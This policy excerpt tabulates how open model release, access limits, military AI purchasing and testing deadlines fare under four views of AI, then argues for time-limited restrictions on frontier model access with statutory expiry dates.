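| Policy | AI is normal | Military AI is the exception | Armed forces are slow too | AI is abnormal everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of capable models | Helps competition and defenders | Gives more armed forces the technology | Little effect, since other barriers remain | Harmful, because nobody can recall a model |
| Strict limits on who can have the best models | Harmful, because power becomes concentrated | Little effect if governments exempt their own forces | Could cut off useful suppliers | Helps by buying time |
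| Faster military purchasing, with tests kept | Helps adoption | Risky until oversight improves | Helps | Could intensify rivalry |
| Deadlines that override testing | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful, because soldiers lose trust | Harmful |

The conflict over access is the hardest to resolve, but a short restriction can serve both sides. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic also extended access to government partners. Limiting a model for a few months lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same capability. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the restriction should end once the repairs are done. Those who fear superintelligence would want the power to extend it. A law could provide for both by setting a fixed expiry date and requiring the government to publish its reasons for any extension.
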